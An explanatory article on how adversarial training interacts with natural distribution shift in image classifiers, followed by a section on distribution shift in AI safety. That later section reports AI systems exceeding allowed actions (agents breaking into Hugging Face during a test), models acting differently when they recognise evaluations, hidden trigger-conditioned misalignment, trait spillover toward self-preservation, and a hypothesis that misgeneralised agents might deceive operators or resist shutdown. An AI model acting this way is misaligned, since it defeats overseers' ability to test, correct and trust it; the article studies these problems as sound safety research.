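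The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues used 100 ImageNet categories, because searching for the best budget on all 1,000 would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% with the best ℓ₂ budget. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, reached 59.3%. Adversarial training did not help on two other shifts. On drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), the ordinary and ℓ₂-trained networks both scored 33.2%. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the ordinary network scored 5.9% and the ℓ₂-trained network scored 5.5%.

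The researchers had chosen each budget by its score on the test corruptions, which can make a method look better than it is. When they chose budgets on four other corruptions instead, only one choice changed, and the test score stayed the same.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ₂ adversarial training gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (83.4%) than the seemingly simpler method of adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.05 to every CIFAR-10 training image (80.5%). The network trained with noise had overfitted to the strength of the noise. Its loss was lowest on images with noise slightly weaker than σ = 0.05 and higher on images with more or less noise, including clean ones.

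This happens because Gaussian noise vectors in high dimensions all have almost the same length. With σ = 0.05, the noisy training images all lie about 2.77 from the originals, and the objective does not control the loss at smaller distances. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss in a ball around each image, which includes the original image itself, and Kireev and colleagues did not see this overfitting with it.

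Adding noise of σ = 0.1 to only half the images largely solved the problem, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 85.0%. On the 100 ImageNet categories, noise on every image gave 46.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training, while noise on half of them gave 55.2%. These scores overstate the general benefit of noise training, since the test corruptions include noise. Adversarial training scored nearly as high on CIFAR-10 without training on any of the test corruptions.

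The best ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, yet it protects against the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which move an image by between 0.43 and 12.95 on average, depending on their type and severity. For noise, this fits Ford and colleagues' linear formula, in which a small increase in the distance to the nearest error greatly reduces the error rate.

### Why noise improves and fog worsens

The average hides large differences between corruptions. The table gives some of Kireev and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C.

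| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise on half the images | ℓ₂ adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 90.8% | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 79.3% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
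| Average of 15 | 74.6% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 82.9% |

Yin, Lopes and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as fur. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency variation and blur removes it, while fog and lower contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Training with noise or attacks makes a network rely less on high frequencies, so it becomes less sensitive to noise and blur but more dependent on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

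Suppose a network learns to average the pixels in each 4 × 4 block. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel shrinks to 0.1/√16 = 0.025 in the averages. Fog that adds 0.1 to all 16 pixels still adds 0.1 to their average, and the averaging removes fine detail that the network might have used to identify the object through the fog.

The results for fog and contrast fit this account. As Kireev and colleagues increased the ℓ₂ budget from 0 to 0.1 to 1, accuracy in fog fell from 88.5% to 77.5% to 54.1%. But brightness changes are also low-frequency, and they barely affected the adversarially trained network. Frequency alone therefore does not determine which corruptions adversarial training makes harder for a network.

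AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids most of the loss in fog. It trains on clean and attacked images together but keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for each, and after training it uses only those from clean images. In the comparison above, it scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, but was less robust to noise than ℓ₂ adversarial training. On average it was only 0.2 points better than plain ℓ∞ adversarial training, and it can take up to 50% longer to train. Its main advantages over ℓ∞ training were on clean images, where it scored 94.7% against 93.3%, and on corruptions such as fog.

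### How resisting attacks can favour a spurious feature

Adversarial training can do harm, even with plenty of data, under natural shifts that break the relation between an object and its background, which corruptions usually leave intact. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained why with a linear model that predicts a number y from a list of features x with weights θ.

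On one example, the model's error is |y − θ·x|. An attacker who may change x by at most ε in the ℓp norm can raise the error to

|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖θ‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε, so the added error is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ₁ attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the added error is ε times that absolute weight. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual.

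Suppose y equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both, then make the same perfect predictions on clean data. They differ in how much an attacker can add to the error:

| Attacker's norm | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ₂ | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

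When x₂ = x₁ in the training data, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same predictions, so they have the same ordinary training loss. ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ adversarial training favors (½, ½), because a perturbation of a given size can change the output less when the weight is split across two features. If the relation reverses in a new setting, so that x₂ = −x₁, the weights (½, ½) always predict zero, while (1, 0) still predicts perfectly.

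Under ℓ∞ attacks, spreading the weight across features doesn't help, but the scale of the features matters. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one (x₂ = 3x₁), the weights (0, ⅓) also predict perfectly and cut the attacker's gain to ⅓ε, so adversarial training would favour the spurious feature alone. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Larger attack budgets increased reliance on the spurious features under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but under ℓ∞ they did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale.

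### Tests on twenty networks

To see whether this happens in image classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions on five datasets. The twenty networks combined two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms (ℓ₂ and ℓ∞) and five perturbation budgets.

ImageNet-9 gives the most direct evidence. One version places each object on a background from another image of the same class, and another uses a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures reliance on backgrounds. This difference was larger than for the ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ₂ perturbations and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary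 ResNet-50.

On Waterbirds, the gap in accuracy between common and rare combinations of bird and background was larger for all ten ℓ₂-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. The team trained only a new last layer for this task, on the usual unbalanced images, so the result may reflect how that layer weighted the features. Balanced data might have narrowed the gap.

Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background of images in two other datasets and compared how much accuracy fell. Networks trained with larger ℓ₂ budgets were relatively less sensitive to the object in both datasets. With ℓ∞ training, this was true only in RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, and not in Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that backgrounds are a smaller-scale feature when there are many similar classes, which would fit the theory.

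ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, provides weaker evidence. The adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, whereas all the networks kept about the same fraction on ImageNet-C. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ImageNet, and less accurate models often keep a smaller fraction of their accuracy under shift, even when they lie on the same accuracy line.

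Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that the tint correlated with the class. If the test images had the same correlation, networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, which suggests that relying on a shortcut like the tint can make a network harder to attack.

### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce reliance on shortcuts

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the conflict disappears. They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, each following a bell curve around a centre that depends on the class. They varied how far apart the class centres were for each feature and how often the spurious feature matched the label in training. Their analysis replaced adversarial training with a simpler procedure:

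1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Shift every training example in the direction that most hurts this classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted examples, and test it on clean data where the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

Under ℓ₂ attacks, the second classifier generally did no better than the first and sometimes did worse. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it did better across a wide range of settings when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, it did better only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious feature did.

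A rough calculation with invented figures shows how adversarial training can favor either the core feature or the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attack shifts both features by the same amount, say 0.01, which removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. Suppose that, for the positive class, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature is 2 when it matches the label and −2 when it does not. If the spurious feature matches 60% of the time, its average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The attack removes 2.5% of that average but only 1% of the core feature's, so adversarial training favors relying more on the core feature. If the spurious feature matches 95% of the time, its average is 1.8 and the attack removes only about 0.6% of it, so adversarial training favors the spurious feature.

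Real adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, matched the results of the simplified procedure. But all the experiments used artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. The work therefore qualifies Moayeri and colleagues' findings but does not overturn them. Their theory also makes an exception for ℓ∞ attacks in some cases, and some of their ℓ∞-trained networks did not rely more on backgrounds.

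### Does adversarial robustness survive a natural shift?

A defence also has to work on images from a new setting, since an attacker can target those. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked 706 models on images from the training distribution and on shifted images, with the same norm and budget for both. The shifts included 15 simulated corruptions and, for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, four natural shifts such as rebuilt test sets and renditions.

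| Training | Average fall in accuracy under attack | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 43% |

The fall varied by shift. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the average fall was 9 points under Gaussian noise, 30 under fog, 32 under low contrast and 38 on renditions. One method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, so a good average does not rule out a severe failure on one corruption.

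Models that were more robust on familiar images lost more points under shift. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% on familiar images to 44.4% on shifted ones, a loss of 26 points, while the weakest model listed fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18. However, the best model lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy (37% against 42%) and remained more accurate after the shift, so at least some of its advantage on familiar images carried over.

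For most shifts, accuracy under attack on shifted images was close to a linear function of accuracy under attack on familiar images. Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical model that resists every attack on familiar images, which gives the ceilings in the table. The ceilings depend on this long extrapolation and on the choice of scale. The lines were fitted to raw percentages, but on the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for ordinary accuracy, any rising line approaches 100% on shifted images as accuracy on familiar images approaches 100%. The low ceilings are therefore better evidence of slow progress than of a fixed limit. For fog on ImageNet, each 10-point gain in accuracy under attack on familiar images brought only about one point on foggy ones.

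Extra training data, newer architectures and larger models improved accuracy under attack on shifted images, though the gains beyond the trend were mostly small. Adversarial training made accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images easier to predict from accuracy on clean ones, with R² rising to about 0.8 for Gaussian noise.

### Robust image encoders in multimodal models

Many models that answer questions about images use an encoder such as CLIP's, which is often the part that attackers exploit. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA, an open model, with several adversarially trained encoders in place of its original one. The table shows average scores on clean images and under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255. The caption score measures similarity to human-written captions.

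| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE: CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photographs | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Smaller encoder trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L: trained on attacked web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

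AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, kept most of CLIP's clean performance and resisted attacks far better than FARE. Broad training data seems to matter for adversarial robustness, as it does for natural shifts. The order of training also mattered. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell to 54.8 and accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

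The accuracy losses on clean images fit the frequency account. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, FARE scored 31.0% and CLIP 42.9%. On VizWiz, which uses blind people's photos and their questions about them, the two scored about the same (43.7% and 43.6%). Many VizWiz pictures are blurred, so a network that ignores fine detail may lose little accuracy there, but the questions also differ from those in the other tests, which could also explain the result.

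A test of whether models report objects that are absent from a picture gives weak evidence of reliance on context. The questions in one part are about randomly chosen objects, and those in another are about objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. CLIP scored 2.8 points lower on the second part than on the first, FARE 3.2 and AdvXLCLIP-L 4.4. After adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA, the difference with AdvXLCLIP-L grew to 5.7 points. Moayeri and colleagues' theory predicts this direction, but the differences are small and could have other causes.

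### Choosing between the two goals

The two goals align when the expected changes resemble noise or blur, and conflict when they resemble fog or when the background stops predicting the label. Even where they align, they call for different budgets, as Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 shows:

| ℓ∞ budget in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82.0% | 19.4% |
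| 4/255 | 80.2% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 75.5% | 48.8% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 52.5% |

Methods that target only corruptions can leave a model with almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues tested two leading models from a public ranking for common corruptions, one of them from Kireev and colleagues' work. Without attacks, the two models scored 83.5% and 80.3% on shifted images, while a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 64.6%. Under attack on unshifted images, they scored 1.0% and 0.1%, while the ResNet-18 scored 49.4%.

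Adversarial training with small perturbations can improve robustness to corruptions when combined with data augmentation. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the network's internal features as well as its input. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on corrupted ImageNet images, but lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 88.4% to 87.1%.

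Training on worst-case versions of the natural changes themselves, such as blur or darkness, can make a network less robust when there are few training examples. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that remove information about the class, including small black masks on CIFAR-10 and motion blur and darkening on Waterbirds. When data were scarce, adversarial training produced more errors than ordinary training, even under the same attack used in training.

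They proved this for a linear classifier on data with many random features and one informative feature, whose class centres are a distance r apart. If training attacks shift the informative feature by up to ε, its weight relative to the random features is proportional to r − 2ε. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the relative weight falls to a quarter of its value under ordinary training. The random features can still separate a small training set by chance, so the classifier relies on them more. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against masks outperformed ordinary training once there were enough training images.

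## Why does distribution shift matter for AI safety?

Distribution shift matters for AI safety because people train and test AI systems in some settings and then rely on them in others. In a new setting, a system can lose its skills, or keep them but pursue the wrong goal, which can do more damage. In language models, training on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside that task, and researchers can predict these changes only roughly. Good behaviour in safety tests also does not guarantee good behaviour in use, especially if the model can tell the two apart.

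### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar settings

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists distributional shift among five practical causes of accidents with AI. In its running example, a cleaning robot could damage an office by using harsh products that work on a factory floor, or might try to wash a pet with soap because it had never encountered a pet before.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) focuses mainly on systems that perform badly under distribution shift but still treat their performance as good. A diagnostic model might be so confident in a wrong answer that no doctor reviews the case. A system that manages electricity might wrongly conclude that a region is short of power and overload the grid. Safety checks that depend on a trained model can fail in the same way. For example, a robot that uses a vision model to check that its path is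 clear may get a wrong answer in an unfamiliar scene, without any warning.

Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a model on new data. It should often perform well, and it should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second goal may be achievable even when the first is not, because a model that is useless on new data can still report a large expected error. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels have since made progress on the second goal, but they do worst when a misleading cue makes a model confidently wrong. There may also be no time to ask a person in an emergency.

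### Rare events and attackers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) names robustness as one of four research priorities and focuses on rare events that can do serious harm. For example, a self-driving car has to obey stop signs that are tilted or partly hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but a mistake can kill someone. The paper also argues that matching human performance would not be enough, because people handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly.

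Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that systems built to withstand worst-case attacks might also cope better with unusual natural events. This has turned out to be only partly true for image classifiers, since adversarial training improves accuracy on noisy images but lowers it on foggy ones.

They also called for research on "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. A test of whether the assistant can book flights would not reveal this problem.

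### Skilled behaviour, wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts skilfully in a new setting but earns little reward because its behaviour serves some other objective. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting.

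The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

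Reward alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and kept running past it.

To define the failure precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. Either the agent is maximising some reward function R, or it is an arbitrary program d with no goal:

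p_agent(τ) = sum over all R of (prior probability of R) × p(τ∣R)

p_device(τ) = sum over all d of (prior probability of d) × p(τ∣d)

The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. For example, suppose an agent makes ten moves, with four options for each. If the goal "reach the right-hand wall" has a prior probability of 1% and would produce this path half the time, p_agent is at least 0.005. If programs without a goal produce every path equally often, p_device is (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the goal is by far the better explanation. This comparison depends on the chosen priors, and Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities explicitly only for a simple grid world.

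The CoinRun agent resembles a classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them. In both cases, the training data did not separate the intended feature from an easier one. But the classifier gives one wrong label, while the agent takes a long series of effective actions toward the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may therefore be more dangerous than incompetence, and that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or resist being shut down. The game experiments show that goal misgeneralization occurs but do not test that prediction.

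Varied training data helps with both problems. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it wherever it was placed. Waterbirds has a larger share of images that break the usual pattern (5%), yet ordinary training still does badly on the rarest group. This may be because a network can memorise a few hundred images, whereas the game generates many different levels.

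More varied training does not always work so quickly. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on that location until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice is wrong only in relation to what the designer intended.

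### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can also change a language model's behavior in ways that the training data did not specify. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to about 50% of them.

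Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in their tests when they trained on secure code, or when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered as well as their content. They also distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful answers cover many subjects and serve no single goal.

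Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the usual remedies for misalignment can hide it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

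A model trained on insecure code can seem safe on standard questions but give harmful answers when the prompt resembles its training data. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) told it to write its answers as Python strings. Code-like prompts could also bring out harmful behaviour after training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

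Dubiński and colleagues also retested the case in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave harmful answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts. The earlier clean result therefore depended partly on which questions the researchers asked.

### Reinforcement learning that selects a behaviour

Further training can even make a model worse at questions it is able to answer. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck, et al., 2026) shows how, using a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about half the time each. Alice answers correctly if the prompt is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B. Bob does the reverse.

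They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B, because the model almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B instead made it answer as Bob. Gemma had scored 65% before any of this fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability it already had.

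A simple model explains the result. Let behaviour i have the weight wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …) and earn an average reward rᵢ in training. Following the gradient of the expected reward changes each score ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

If Alice and Bob each have a weight of ½ and earn 0.6 and 0 on label A, the average is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Their scores keep moving apart until Alice has almost all the weight. Refusals on label B aren't penalized, because the training contains no such questions.

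In another experiment, the labels were years and the model could behave in three ways, answering questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Unlike a model with outdated knowledge, this one could have answered the 2027 questions, because they did not depend on the date. Regular retraining on recent tasks might therefore not fix behaviour on future ones.

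However, Barzdukas and colleagues designed all three behaviours to refuse questions from 2027, so the zero follows from the design. Their experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has, but not that ordinary training creates such behaviours. Most of the tests also used small models and easy questions with artificial labels.

### Predicting what training will change

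Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such side effects in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They studied 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to flatter users, in three language models. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured the change in all the others, which they call spillover. To strengthen a trait, they used a system prompt, a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

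The table shows how well different predictors ranked the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
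| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction (trait B on trait A) | 0.18 |

The best predictor requires first running the same training on other models. The third row shows that much of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. In one model, these general changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its version from before assistant training, so fine-tuning may partly undo assistant training.

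Strengthening harmless traits sometimes strengthened harmful ones. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training a model to claim to be sentient raised its tendency to preserve itself by 1.10. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used one language model as judge. Their examples may also have displayed several traits at once, in which case some of the spillover would be ordinary learning from the examples. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

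### A safety test is a distribution too

A safety test measures a model's failure rate on the distribution its prompts come from. If a model behaves well on all 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the test gives no such limit for other prompts.

Suppose that 1% of real conversations ask for answers in a code format, and that a model gives harmful answers in 22% of those and in no others. A test without such prompts would find no failures, whatever its size, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 2,200 harmful answers daily. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain none of these failures about 11% of the time. A model can have a low overall failure rate and still do badly on one group of inputs, just as it can with a high average accuracy.

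The problem is harder if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model could then behave well only when tested, and more test prompts of the same kind would not reveal this. More capable models are likely to detect more differences between tests and real use, so the gap between their behavior in the two settings could widen as models improve.

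Developers report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always put these into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

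OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, show how distribution shift complicates a good result. That July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

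The 48% shows that the test can expose the behaviour, so Astra's zero is some evidence of improvement. But Astra also voiced much more evaluation awareness than Sol, as the news site Transformer reported. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded from this that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A model that recognises a test may still act the same way in real use, so awareness is not itself misbehaviour. OpenAI added in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

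Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, up from "very low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### Do methods from classification carry over?

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) sorts distribution shifts by cause, such as biased selection of training data or spurious correlations, and matches each cause with specific safety problems. It argues that some methods for handling a shift also serve a safety goal. In other cases, the shift and the safety problem have the same mathematical form, so methods for one can be adapted to the other.

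One of Liu and colleagues' examples is data pruning, which means choosing a small part of a dataset so that a model trained on it still works well on the whole. The developer deliberately creates a covariate shift between the selected data and the full data, so methods for correcting covariate shift, such as reweighting the training examples, may help. Liu and colleagues count this as a safety benefit because cheaper training lets more researchers build and examine advanced models.

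That example is far from the failures that worried Langosco or Dubiński and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cover security, fairness, trustworthiness and access to AI research, so their correspondences don't show that the same methods would correct a wrong goal or prevent emergent misalignment. The CoinRun results are better evidence for their general claim, because varied training data made the agent less likely to pursue the wrong goal, much as it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

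Classification methods also usually assume that each input has a correct label, and many require a list of the groups or settings that matter. Developers of an assistant that answers any question have no such list. In the recipe experiment, fish was an ordinary shortcut because it predicted poison in the training data, and the usual remedy would be to add harmless fish recipes. But a developer who did not know about the poisoned recipes would have no reason to add harmless ones, or to test the model on questions about fishing trips.

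Evaluation awareness fits the theory of natural shift least well. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the difference between test and use depends partly on the model, as it does under adversarial attack. Training on more realistic tests might improve behaviour everywhere, or it might only teach the model to recognise tests better. Adversarial training is also hard to apply, because the difference between a test and real use has no obvious equivalent of the perturbation budget.
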